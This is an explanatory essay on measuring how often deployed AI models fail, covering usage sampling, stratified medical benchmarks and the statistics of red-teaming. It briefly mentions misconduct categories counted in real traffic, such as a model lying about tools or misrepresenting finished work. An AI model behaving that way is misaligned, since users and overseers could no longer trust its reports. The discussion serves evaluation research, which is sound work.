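Anthropic regularly publishes the Economic Index, a study of what people do with its Claude models. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic counted more than 3,000 different work tasks in conversations on Claude.ai, its chat service. The ten most common made up 24% of the sample. The Decoder reports from the next edition that the top ten's share fell to 19% over the three months to February.

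At least five percentage points of the traffic moved from the old top ten tasks to other tasks in three months, because the old top ten can't have had a larger share in February than the new top ten. This assumes that Anthropic classified tasks the same way both times. The true movement could be much larger, because this figure doesn't include changes among the other tasks.

Some of that movement was between products. Coding remained the most common use, but it was shifting to the API, where Anthropic's coding agent accounted for a growing share. A tester who sampled only Claude.ai might conclude that people were asking for less help with code when they were asking for it through the API instead. People also use chat and the API differently. In just over half of the Claude.ai conversations in the January edition, people learned something, worked through a task step by step or asked for feedback,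 while API users mostly handed whole tasks to the model.

Use may also vary over periods much shorter than three months. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled more densely to track hourly patterns of use. If people ask different medical questions at three in the morning than at noon, a sample from office hours will misrepresent the full range of those questions, however recent it is.

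A change in the mix matters only if the classes that grow have different error rates from the ones that shrink:

change in R = Σ (new share − old share) × error rate

That is why the invented health assistant's average error rate rose from 2.55% to 3.11% when emergencies grew from 1% to 3% of its questions. The added emergencies replaced routine questions, on which its error rate was 28 percentage points lower. The number of mishandled emergencies tripled, from 300 to 900 per 100,000 questions.

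Suppose the company releases an improved model during this change, with an error rate on emergencies of 24% instead of 30%. A simulation on old conversations would forecast a fall in the average error from 2.55% to 2.49%, but after release the company would measure 2.93%. The new model is better on emergencies and no worse on anything else, and the simulation measured its answers correctly. The average error rose instead of falling because the questions changed.

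A company that had kept the three classes separate could correct the forecast as soon as it learned the new shares, without running the model again. Reweighting the classes can't correct for changes within a class. If the new emergencies were also harder, so that the improved model failed on 35% of them, the average failure rate would be 3.26%, and the company could learn this only from fresh conversations.

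Williams and colleagues found something similar in real traffic. For a typical category, the failure rate varied more while one model was in use than it changed from one model to the next. OpenAI had also updated the models' hidden instructions during those periods, so shifts in use don't explain all of the variation within them. Their analysis suggests drawing prefixes from the most recent weeks. In the main study, they had used a longer window to try to cover more kinds of use.

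### Outsiders and new products

Only the company that runs a chatbot has its conversations, and it can't simply hand them to a regulator or a university. OpenAI therefore tested a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to OpenAI's models in return for agreeing to let their conversations be published.

Williams and colleagues replaced the last reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations with replies from recent models to forecast rates of failure in ChatGPT. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when the same method used recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly picked which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

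Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found a correlation of 0.65 between the WildChat rates and the true ones, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the true rate. This is better than one might expect from volunteers' conversations with models that are now obsolete. With errors of that size, a forecast of 10 failures per 100,000 replies is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 110. Such forecasts can separate common failures from very rare ones, but they can't establish whether a model meets a limit of 20 per 100,000.

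WildChat did worst where use has changed most. Six of the categories, including lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work, are closely connected with models that act as agents. Sheahan and Carroll report that the raw errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the rest. Such ratios can become very large when one of the rates is close to zero, but a second measure that allows for small counts also showed significantly larger errors. Weighting can't turn short conversations into long tasks with tools, and about two-thirds of the WildChat sample had no more than two messages from the user, while 3% consisted only of a greeting.

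Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. When the researchers hid it from the grader, the average error for the misconduct categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. The lack of recent conversations probably hinders outsiders more, at least for agents.

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a pilot of another way to give outsiders access. The participants were groups at Stanford and Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group wrote questions about how people use Claude. Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations per group, and the researchers saw only counts and summaries. The samples excluded conversations from Team, Enterprise and API customers.

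Summaries could supply the weights that a public test set lacks, though they can't serve as test cases. If emergencies were 0.5% of the health questions in WildChat and 3% in current use, a tester could count each of WildChat's emergencies six times. This would correct the proportions but wouldn't make the conversations more recent. The weights would also depend on how Claude sorts conversations. Anthropic warns that if a question requires Claude to find a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however minor.

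A product has no past conversations to sample before its first release. Its maker can use conversations from a public collection or a similar product, but this adds error. The maker can also start with a small group of users. OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before it released GPT-5.5, but early partners may not resemble later users.

An established product faces the same problem on a smaller scale whenever it gains a new ability. If the health assistant learns to read photographs of skin, its old conversations won't include any photographs it could read. The company can simulate how the new model answers the old questions, but this won't test how well it reads photographs, which is the part of the update that most needs testing. The old sample also leaves out people who will start using the product because of the new feature.

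### One company's own traffic

The frame is much easier to define inside a single organisation. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) describes how T-Tech built a benchmark from the requests of its own applications. T-Tech runs language models on its own servers for more than 200 of these applications, many of which send the same wording repeatedly with only a name or a number changed. It wanted one model to take over work from many others, so it needed a test that reflected the whole mix of requests.

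The team started with about 100,000 queries from one month and compared several ways of choosing among them. They measured variety by how little the wording of two chosen queries overlapped on average, and similarity to real traffic by the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of proportions are identical and grows as they differ more.

| Method of choosing queries | Variety of wording | Distance from real mix of applications | Distance from real mix of tasks |
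|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random sample | 0.653 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Most varied queries first | 0.944 | 0.683 | 0.019 |
| By template | 0.953 | 0.281 | 0.015 |

The random sample matched the full set of queries almost perfectly, but it contained many near-duplicates. Selecting queries only for variety badly distorted the mix of applications. The team's method groups queries that share a template and gives each group places in the sample in proportion to the square root of its size. A template with 10,000 queries then gets ten times as many places as one with 100, instead of a hundred times.

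Tsymboi and colleagues conclude that this improves coverage without sacrificing representativeness, but the distance of 0.281, compared with 0.001 for the random sample, suggests that some representativeness is lost. The company could correct for this when estimating the average error in real use, because it knows how often each template occurs. Weighting each test query by the square root of its template's size would restore the original proportions.

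Grading is easier too, because much of the work has a right answer. Sorting texts into categories and extracting information from them made up about 63% of the traffic. For these tasks, another model wrote reference answers and human annotators checked them. Open-ended work, such as summaries, was graded with a different method. Agreement between the automatic grader and human experts, measured by kappa, rose from 0.62 when one method was used for everything to 0.85 when each kind of task had its own.

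T-Tech's adapted model scored 69.6 on the resulting benchmark, compared with 65.8 for a model about seven times its size. Six months after its introduction, the adapted model was handling half of the platform's traffic, about 116 million requests a month, so the applications' owners evidently found it good enough to use. Testing whether the benchmark also predicts how often the model fails would require comparing forecasts with outcomes, as OpenAI did.

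The company runs the servers, and each request comes from an application that somebody in the company built for a purpose, so much less of the use in this frame falls under "Everything Else" than in ChatGPT's. New uses still appear, because teams create and retire applications faster than most applications can accumulate enough traffic for a reliable trial. Tsymboi and colleagues therefore also tested the model on public benchmarks of general ability, and chose a one-month window for their own benchmark to match the company's production cycle.

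## Can a suite of tests sorted by task or ability do the job instead?

T-Tech could have restored the true proportions of its benchmark because its logs showed how often each template occurred. A tester without such logs can still build a stratified suite by listing the kinds of task a model should handle, collecting cases of each kind and scoring each kind separately. Such a suite doesn't depend on past conversations, and it can contain as many emergencies as the tester wants. But somebody has to choose the kinds of task, and anyone who wants an overall score also has to choose how much weight each kind gets.

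### What stratifying buys

Suppose stratum k has a share Wₖ of the target distribution, and the model's average loss on the nₖ test cases from that stratum is L̄ₖ. The estimate of the overall error rate is then

R̂ = Σ Wₖ · L̄ₖ

If the tester draws the cases within each stratum at random, the standard error (roughly, how far the estimate typically falls from the true value) is

SE = √(Σ Wₖ² · sₖ² / nₖ)

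where sₖ² is the variance of the loss within the stratum. For an error rate of p, that variance is p(1 − p).

With 1,000 cases to spend on the invented health assistant, a tester could divide them in several ways.

| Division of the cases | Routine / serious / emergency | Standard error of the average | Standard error of the emergency error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to use | 900 / 90 / 10 | 0.49 points | 14.5 points |
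| Equal numbers | 333 / 333 / 333 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| Most precise average | 839 / 131 / 30 | 0.48 | 8.4 |
| A compromise | 700 / 150 / 150 | 0.50 | 3.7 |

A proportional test has only ten emergency questions. If the assistant gets three of them wrong, its true error rate on emergencies could plausibly be anywhere from a few per cent to about 60%. Using equal numbers of each type of question reduces that uncertainty to about five percentage points either way, but makes the overall average less precise, because the test then has fewer of the routine questions that account for most of that average.

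Neyman, whose 1934 paper discredited selection by judgement, also showed that the average is most precise when cases are taken in proportion to Wₖ · sₖ. Here his rule triples the number of emergencies but barely makes the average more precise. The compromise is more useful because it estimates the average about as well as the proportional test does and removes three quarters of the uncertainty about emergencies.

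Deciding how many cases to take from each stratum is therefore fairly easy. Setting the weights is harder, because the standard error formula treats them as known. An outdated weight biases the estimate as much in a suite of a million cases as in one of 1,000. Weights also can't correct for test cases that are easier than real ones.

### Strata chosen by clinicians

MedHELM, a suite of medical tests led from Stanford, takes its strata from a list of clinicians' tasks. To build the list, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025, *MedHELM*) started with a published review and worked with one clinician to sort its tasks into 98 tasks, 21 subcategories and five categories, such as clinical decision support and patient communication. They then surveyed 29 practising clinicians, who put 96.7% of the subcategories in the intended category and rated the list 4.21 out of 5 for comprehensiveness. After 107 comments,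 the list grew to 121 tasks in 22 subcategories.

The survey is decent evidence of coverage, at least as clinicians see it. But neither part included questions about how often each task comes up or how much harm a mistake would do, so the survey provides no weights for the tasks.

The later version in *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) has 37 benchmarks, with at least one for each of the 22 subcategories. Fifteen subcategories have only one benchmark, so a single dataset represents all the tasks in each.

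Bedi and colleagues give every benchmark equal weight in a model's average score, regardless of the benchmark's size. In the later version, clinical decision support has 12 benchmarks and administration has five, so decision support counts 2.4 times as much. The ratio reflects which datasets existed or were practical to build. A hospital that wanted help mainly with scheduling and billing would choose very different weights.

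Counting the five categories equally would barely change the averages of the 2026 paper's nine models, which are now old. OpenAI's o3-mini would move from 0.77 to 0.76, and DeepSeek R1 would stay at 0.75. The weighting matters more to somebody choosing between these two. Both won 66% of their comparisons with other models, but DeepSeek R1 scored higher in patient communication (0.89 against 0.84) and o3-mini scored higher in clinical decision support (0.77 against 0.70).

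MedHELM's public leaderboard ranks models by this win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins. According to Good Judgment Open (2026), GPT-5 led on 5 February 2026 with a mean win rate of 0.703. A model's win rate can fall when stronger models are added, even if its own answers stay the same, so it isn't an estimate of R, the average error.

### Conversations with rubrics

OpenAI's HealthBench consists of 5,000 conversations, each with a physician-written rubric that lists what a good reply should or shouldn't do. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria in total. The conversations are sorted into seven themes, including emergency referrals, context-seeking and global health, according to the National Law Review's *HealthBench*. Rubrics make open-ended answers easier to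 grade because the grader can check specific points, such as whether a reply includes a question about how long a fever has lasted, instead of judging the whole reply at once.

The conversations are a poor guide to how often models fail. Some are synthetic, others come from people who were trying to make models fail, and OpenAI selected the conversations for difficulty.

Its successor, *HealthBench Professional* (2026), is closer to real work. Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues collected 15,079 candidate examples, each a conversation between a physician and ChatGPT for Clinicians, and kept 525. They favored examples that were difficult for recent OpenAI models, making these about 3.5 times as common in the final set as among the candidates. In about a third of the final examples, physicians were deliberately testing the model's limits.

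A tester who knew which examples were difficult could give them less weight and recover the proportions in the candidate pool. But that pool may not resemble how clinicians in general use ChatGPT. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026) reports that the contributors were 190 physicians in 50 countries. Physicians who agree to write test cases for OpenAI may well use its products differently from their colleagues.

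At its release in April 2026, ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0, compared with 48.1 for the underlying GPT-5.4 model and 43.7 for physicians with unlimited time and web access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Its lead over the physicians depends heavily on the mix of tasks. In OpenMFM's breakdown, the lead was 8 points on patient care questions, 11 on medical research and 32 on writing and documentation, which makes up 27% of the benchmark. For a doctor who never uses the product to write notes, the relevant lead is much smaller than the overall one.

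### Equal weights are still weights

*InclusionMed* (2026), an index published in November, sorts existing medical benchmarks into nine cells by whom they serve (patients and the public, healthcare professionals, or administrators) and by ability (knowledge, reasoning, or agency, which means carrying out actions and producing finished work). From 388 candidates, it keeps four public benchmarks and adds a private one of its own. These five cover three of the nine cells, and none is mainly about helping patients.

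Each of the five benchmarks counts for 20% of the index. The smallest has 22 tasks in medical computing, and the largest, HealthBench Professional, has 525 clinicians' conversations, so one computing task counts as much as about 24 conversations. Four of the benchmarks, with 80% of the weight, concern healthcare professionals. The fifth concerns administrators, and none concerns patients.

The published scores for each group and ability make it possible to try other weights.

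| Weighting | Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five benchmarks equally (the published index) | 49.1 | 48.9 | 45.1 | 42.9 |
| Professionals and administrators equally | 40.2 | 38.9 | 34.2 | 36.2 |
| Reasoning and agency equally | 50.0 | 50.1 | 47.4 | 44.3 |
| Reasoning only | 54.2 | 55.4 | 58.7 | 51.0 |

GPT-6 Astra ranks fourth of the 22 models in the published index, but would rank seventh if the two groups of users were weighted equally. It ranks first for reasoning. The team suggests that later work vary the weights and leave out one benchmark at a time to see which comparisons still hold.

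The three leading models are within 0.2 points of each other, and the suite is too small to separate them. With only 22, 75 and 100 tasks in three of the five benchmarks, the standard error of one model's index score could be as large as 2.7 points. (The error in a comparison of two models is smaller than this suggests, because both attempt the same tasks, but it is unlikely to be as small as 0.2.)

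Scores within a stratum are often more useful than the index. On the psychiatric cases in HealthBench Professional, GPT-6 Astra scored 70.2 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 45.4, even though Claude Fable 5.1 ranks higher overall. That difference should matter much more to a psychiatric clinic than the overall ranking, but the clinic should find out how many psychiatric cases there were before relying on the figures.

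The team dropped the original HealthBench because its scores no longer separated the models well, and it dropped three tests of medical knowledge because the models' scores were close to the maximum. This makes sense for an index that ranks models, but it makes the suite less representative. For the invented health assistant, the routine questions would be dropped first, since every decent model gets about 98% of them right. Without them, the assistant's measured error rate would be 7.5% instead of 2.55%. A suite rebuilt every year from questions that are still hard for models can't show whether their error rate in ordinary use is rising or falling.

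Companies with many users could provide better weights. Health accounts for more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages, according to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026). That figure would be the weight of health questions in a suite for ChatGPT as a whole. A suite for health alone would need the shares of health messages that concern emergencies, insurance problems and every other health topic.

### Strata from the labour market

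Labour statistics provide weights that no AI company controls. At OpenAI, Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) used these statistics to build GDPval. They chose nine large sectors of the American economy and, within those, 44 occupations that involve mostly computer work and account for a large share of wages. Experienced professionals then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs. Other professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which.

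*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests models on 240 real paid freelance projects. A model succeeds on a project if its result is at least as good as the human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of them. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, the standard error of the highest score is about three points, so Fable's lead is far too large to be chance.

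These suites come closer than most to having a population that somebody can count. Governments know how many people work as nurses or accountants and what they earn. They know much less about how often an accountant performs each task, so weighting the tasks within each occupation is still a problem. Freelance projects are also easier to test than work that depends on colleagues and changes halfway through, because they come with a written brief and end in a file that the client can inspect.

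A suite weighted by wages would also give no weight to unpaid uses, such as a parent asking a chatbot about a child's rash. It might be representative for an economist who wants to forecast automation, but it would omit much of what concerns a medical regulator.

### How the makers of benchmarks choose their questions

Sorting tests into strata doesn't help much if the questions within each stratum are a poor sample of it. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how researchers choose those questions. With 29 expert reviewers, they read 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences up to 2024. They studied construct validity, or whether a test measures the ability or property it is named after.

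They report that 27.0% of the benchmarks used convenience sampling (taking whatever data was easily available), while 17.1% used random or stratified sampling. In another passage, they give 27.0% as the share that combined convenience sampling with other methods, and say a further 12.3% relied on it entirely. The most common approach, which 55.2% of the benchmarks used at least in part, was to define a range of tasks and deliberately pick questions from it. That can give good coverage, but it provides no margin of error for a larger population of tasks.

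Bean and colleagues give AIME, an American mathematics competition, as an example of how reusing convenient questions can limit a test. AIME doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. If a researcher reuses those problems to test mathematical ability, the score won't show how well the model handles harder numbers.

Only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The reviewers had to make many judgements, and two reviewers coding the same article agreed moderately (a kappa of 0.52), but small errors in these percentages wouldn't change the overall conclusion. Formulas like the standard error formula above assume random sampling within strata, and at most about one benchmark in six uses anything close to that.

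### Measuring abilities instead of tasks

If nobody can list all the tasks, a tester might instead measure the abilities that tasks require. A person who can follow a long argument and knows some pharmacology can probably answer a question about drug interactions that isn't on any exam. The same may be true of a model. If so, a modest suite could help predict how the model will perform in uses the suite doesn't cover.

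Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) develop this idea in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. They wrote 18 rubrics for grading how much a question demands of a particular ability or kind of knowledge, and had a language model apply them to questions from 63 tasks. They then related the successes and failures of 15 models to those demands. In the simplest version, with one ability, the chance of success is

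P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(a − d)))

where a is the model's ability, d is the demand of the question and k sets how sharply success falls as demand rises. With k = 2, a model of ability 4 would succeed on 88% of questions at level 3, half of those at level 4 and 12% of those at level 5.

To predict performance on a new question, the tester grades the question's demands and looks up the model's abilities. Zhou and colleagues found that these predictions were more accurate than those of two less transparent methods, especially for tasks and benchmarks that the predictor had not seen. Accuracy on unseen tasks matters for a general-purpose model because users constantly give it tasks that no tester listed.

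Sorting tests by ability doesn't remove the need for a target distribution. To calculate an average error, the tester must know how often people ask questions with each combination of demands. The scales must also include whatever decides success in practice. In Hua and colleagues' case of a suspected pulled muscle, the model needed to ask, unprompted, about long journeys and contraception. A scale derived from questions that already contain all the relevant facts may not measure this ability.

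### Do a few scores predict the rest?

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, found that even two numbers per model go a long way. They gathered published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which filled 23.3% of the possible combinations. Then they hid some of the known scores and tried to recover them. After rescaling the scores, they modelled each one as

score = overall level + model's offset + benchmark's offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

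where u₁ and u₂ describe the model and v₁ and v₂ describe the benchmark. With half of a model's scores hidden, the median error of the predictions was 4.6 points. Adding a third pair of numbers made the predictions worse.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos used a model's scores on five benchmarks to predict its other scores, with a median error of 3.93 points. This figure understates the error, because they chose the five benchmarks using the same data. In a stricter test, they predicted the scores of 27 models using only data from models released earlier and five randomly chosen scores from each new model, with a median error of 4.83 points.

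The main one of the two numbers behaved like general capability, since models with a higher value did better on all 133 benchmarks. The other number separated tests of coding and long documents from tests of web research and competition mathematics.

One of their experiments supports the idea of underlying abilities. If benchmarks predicted each other only because they were similar, a mathematics score would be hard to predict without other mathematics scores. But when they removed every benchmark in the same category as the benchmark being predicted, the predictions did not get detectably worse. The predictions did get worse when they instead removed the benchmarks whose scores correlated most closely with that benchmark's, which suggests that the useful correlations cross subject boundaries.

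But strong correlations can arise without a shared ability. Among children aged 4 to 16, height predicts vocabulary quite well, because both increase with age. The 84 models range from Llama 3.2 1B, tiny by current standards, to GPT-5.5, and newer and larger models tend to do better at everything. Their developers also train them with many of the same benchmarks in mind. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite work that links the smaller of their two factors to how much a model had been trained on the kind of task being tested. If a correlation depends on such training, it may disappear for tasks that no developer has trained for.

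Public benchmarks on different subjects also have a lot in common. Most give the model a complete problem whose answer somebody can check. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (Garcia, Sidulova and Badano, 2025), written at the FDA, describes research in which models that did well on multiple-choice medical questions had significant trouble with more complex simulated clinical examinations. In the 2026 MedHELM paper, Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked in the 86th percentile on general benchmarks but only the 44th on medical tasks. With nine models in the medical ranking, this is a fall of roughly four places.

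The evidence therefore supports a strong common factor among public benchmarks, but it can't show that the factor extends to uses unlike any of them. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that their predictions for new models were worse when they used only the oldest models as a guide, and they expect the number of factors might change. They also point out that running a benchmark can reveal where a model fails, which a predicted total can't.

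### Two models with the same index score

Epoch AI, a research group, publishes an index that combines many benchmarks. Epoch's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that the two models roughly tie on this index. When Epoch's staff graded them by hand on tasks drawn from the group's work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the standard Epoch expects of its employees, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2.

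A gap of that size is not very surprising. If prediction errors followed a normal distribution with a median size of 4.6 points, two models with identical predicted scores would differ by 17 points or more on about 8% of benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found more very large errors than a normal distribution would produce, so the actual share should be somewhat higher. So an index that summarizes many tests well may still be little help in choosing between two models for a particular job.

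The gap may also be systematic. An earlier analysis at Epoch, which Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite, split benchmark scores into general capability and a remainder, called "claudiness" in the title, that depended on which company had made the model. Epoch's tasks may happen to require whatever distinguishes Claude models from others, but one organisation's tasks are too narrow a sample to establish this.

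None of the six models Epoch tested met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. On research tasks, they tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. Few benchmarks with a fixed right answer would expose these weaknesses, because whoever wrote the question has already decided what the important finding is.

### Hard for whom?

Case mix matters just as much in comparisons between models and people. In a study published in *Science* in October 2026, Microsoft tested its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians on simulated patients. Both could ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) gives the results for two kinds of case.

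| Cases | MAI-DxO correct | Physicians correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% | 47 points |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 33 points |

The system's lead is 33 + 14w points, where w is the share of cases that are very hard. It wins with any mixture of typical and very hard cases, so a reader can conclude that it did better on these simulated cases without knowing the exact weights. The size of the lead does depend on the weights, and almost no doctor's patients are as puzzling as the ones that reach the journal. Most of the 14-point difference came from the physicians, who scored 11 points higher on the typical cases than on the very hard ones, while the system scored three points lower.

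HealthBench Professional produced the opposite pattern. On typical examples from ordinary work, ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 69.0 and the physicians 55.7, but on difficult ones OpenMFM reports no significant difference between them. The two studies measured different things, so they don't contradict each other, but their results probably differ partly because they defined "difficult" differently. The journal publishes cases that puzzle doctors, while OpenAI rated the difficulty of its examples by how badly its own models did. Cases chosen because one side finds them hard will tend to favour the other side.

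### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

A suite with sensible strata can still face objections about the cases inside them. In a triage test published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies. An overall average could easily have hidden this result, which covers a single stratum and can be interpreted without knowing how common emergencies are.

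The dispute is about whether the test's vignettes (short written descriptions of patients) reflect how people use the product. A person with chest pain might describe it over several messages and answer questions about it. The partial replication with other models gives this objection some support, because the required answer format could reverse a model's result on a case. The test's format may therefore account for some of the 51.6%.

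But a less realistic test isn't necessarily harder. In the Oxford study, models did far better when researchers gave them the whole scenario than when people described it. Vignettes that state all the facts clearly may make ChatGPT Health look better than it would with frightened people who leave some out. Without evidence from real conversations, neither the critics nor the defenders of the test can say whether the true rate is above or below 51.6%.

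OpenAI could find out by taking a random sample of conversations in which users described a possible emergency and having independent clinicians grade the advice. This would test a category chosen for its importance on cases drawn from real use. Clinicians would have to search many ordinary conversations to find enough emergencies, or rely on a model to pick them out. They would also need to look for emergencies that neither the user nor the product had recognised, because bad advice is most likely to do harm in those cases.

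## What can adversarial testing show about failures too rare to sample?

Even a random sample will usually miss a failure that happens once in ten million conversations. ChatGPT gets 40 million healthcare questions a day, so a failure that rare would happen about four times daily among them. To find such failures, testers deliberately search for inputs that make a model fail, which is called adversarial testing or red-teaming. But because the testers choose the inputs, the number of failures they find doesn't show how often those failures happen in ordinary use.

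### How much a clean sample rules out

Suppose a model fails in a proportion p of conversations, and a tester draws n conversations independently. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible, with 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) traces it to a 1983 medical journal article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

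Finding no failures in 100,000 conversations, the number OpenAI drew from WildChat, therefore rules out failure rates above 0.003%. At that rate, 40 million questions a day would still produce 1,200 failures a day. Ruling out a rate of one in ten million takes about 30 million conversations without a failure. A sample of one million would have less than a 10% chance of containing even one such failure.

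The rule also assumes that the tester recognises every failure in the sample, which is optimistic for failures nobody has thought of. Williams and colleagues looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4. They assumed that their audit would catch any kind that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. On those assumptions, they could rule out only new kinds with rates above about 0.0029%, whereas the rule of three would have given a limit of 0.0004%.

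The conversations must also be independent, and prompts in a test set often aren't, because many are variations on a few templates. The same correction applies as for repeated messages from one person. In one of Kaur's examples, a test with groups of 25 similar prompts and a correlation of 0.1 within each group is only as informative as a test with 29% as many independent prompts. For a test of 520 prompts that found no failures, this correction would raise the upper limit on the failure rate from about 0.6% to 2%.

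It can be unclear even what a test has counted. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, which describes a test of 328 prompts, each given to the model five times. For four of the prompts, at least one response was judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The proportion of such prompts is therefore probably between 0.3% and 3.1%. But users receive individual responses, and a reader can't calculate the rate per response because the report doesn't give the number of harmful responses.

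### How far a clean result should change anyone's mind

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate. Kaur asks how much a clean result should change someone's belief that a model is safe. Let p₁ be a failure rate that would make the model unsafe and p₀ a rate that would be acceptable. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is

Λ = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

The tester multiplies the earlier odds that the model is unsafe by Λ. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near zero is strong evidence of safety. The table assumes 520 clean prompts, the number in AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests. In every row, the acceptable rate is half the unsafe one.

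| Unsafe failure rate | Λ after 520 clean prompts | Chance the model is unsafe, if it was 50% before | Clean prompts needed to halve the odds | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 7% | 138 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 44% | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 49% | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 0.997 | 49.9% | 138,629 | 460,514 |

The same clean result is good evidence about a harm that would show up in 1% of prompts but nearly worthless for one that would show up in 0.01%. Kaur uses this to argue against both people who dismiss safety benchmarks altogether and people who cite a clean result without saying which failure rates it excludes.

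How much evidence is enough depends on the stakes. Someone who starts with even odds that a model is unsafe, and thinks releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, should want those odds to fall a hundredfold. That takes 915 prompts without a failure if an unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts, and 92,097 if it fails on 0.01%.

For any budget, this kind of test can't help with failures below a certain rate. If a tester can afford at most 100,000 independent prompts and wants a clean result to at least halve the odds, the unsafe rate must be no lower than about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular harm is rarer than that, since nobody has measured the rates of catastrophic misuse well. The 100,000-prompt limit is also only an assumption about cost. With the 700,000 conversations OpenAI examined for GPT-5.4, the lowest rate would fall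 to about one in 500,000, still 20 times as common as one in ten million.

Kaur also compares a clean result with a single failure. At an unsafe rate of 0.1%, one failure in 520 prompts raises the chance that the model is unsafe from 50% to 61%. For much rarer harms, one failure roughly doubles the odds that the model is unsafe, while a clean result hardly changes them. At an unsafe rate of 1%, both results suggest that the model is acceptable, and Kaur calculates that a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. Even one failure suggests this because an unsafe model would fail about five times in 520 prompts and an acceptable one two or three times.

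### What an attack can establish

A successful attack shows that a failure is possible, which is enough to disprove a claim that it never happens. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof" and do not object to it. Red-teaming can also reveal kinds of failure that nobody had thought to count.

Adversarial testing doesn't show how often a failure happens. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search can find failures too rare ever to come up in practice and miss others because it covered the wrong inputs. An attack may depend on a message that no ordinary user would write. That is little reassurance if malicious users would exploit the failure, because they can search for it too and share what they find.

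An unsuccessful attack is harder to interpret, but Kaur's formula still applies if p₁ is replaced with q₁, the chance that the attack succeeds against an unsafe model, and p₀ with q₀, the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. If a team of experts can break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a failed attempt lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 0.9/0.1, or nine. A tester would need about 4,400 fixed prompts to learn as much at an unsafe rate of 0.1%.

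A second team also breaks 90% of unsafe models, but it breaks 85% of acceptable ones too. When this team fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall only by a factor of 1.5. Even five independent failures lower the odds slightly less than one failure by the first team. Because both teams break the same share of unsafe models, a report that gave only that rate couldn't show which team's failure was more reassuring. Kaur's figures are illustrative and don't describe any real team.

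To estimate q₁, testers need a model they know is unsafe, so they can measure how often the attack works on it. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the resulting rate. Estimating q₀ is harder, because testers must establish that a model is acceptable before attacking it.

Adversarial testing can also easily break the independence assumption. An expert who sends 100 messages, adapting each one to the last reply, has run one trial. Counting each message as a separate trial would overstate the amount of evidence by up to a factor of 100. A second trial has to start again with a different person or starting point and carry nothing over from the first.

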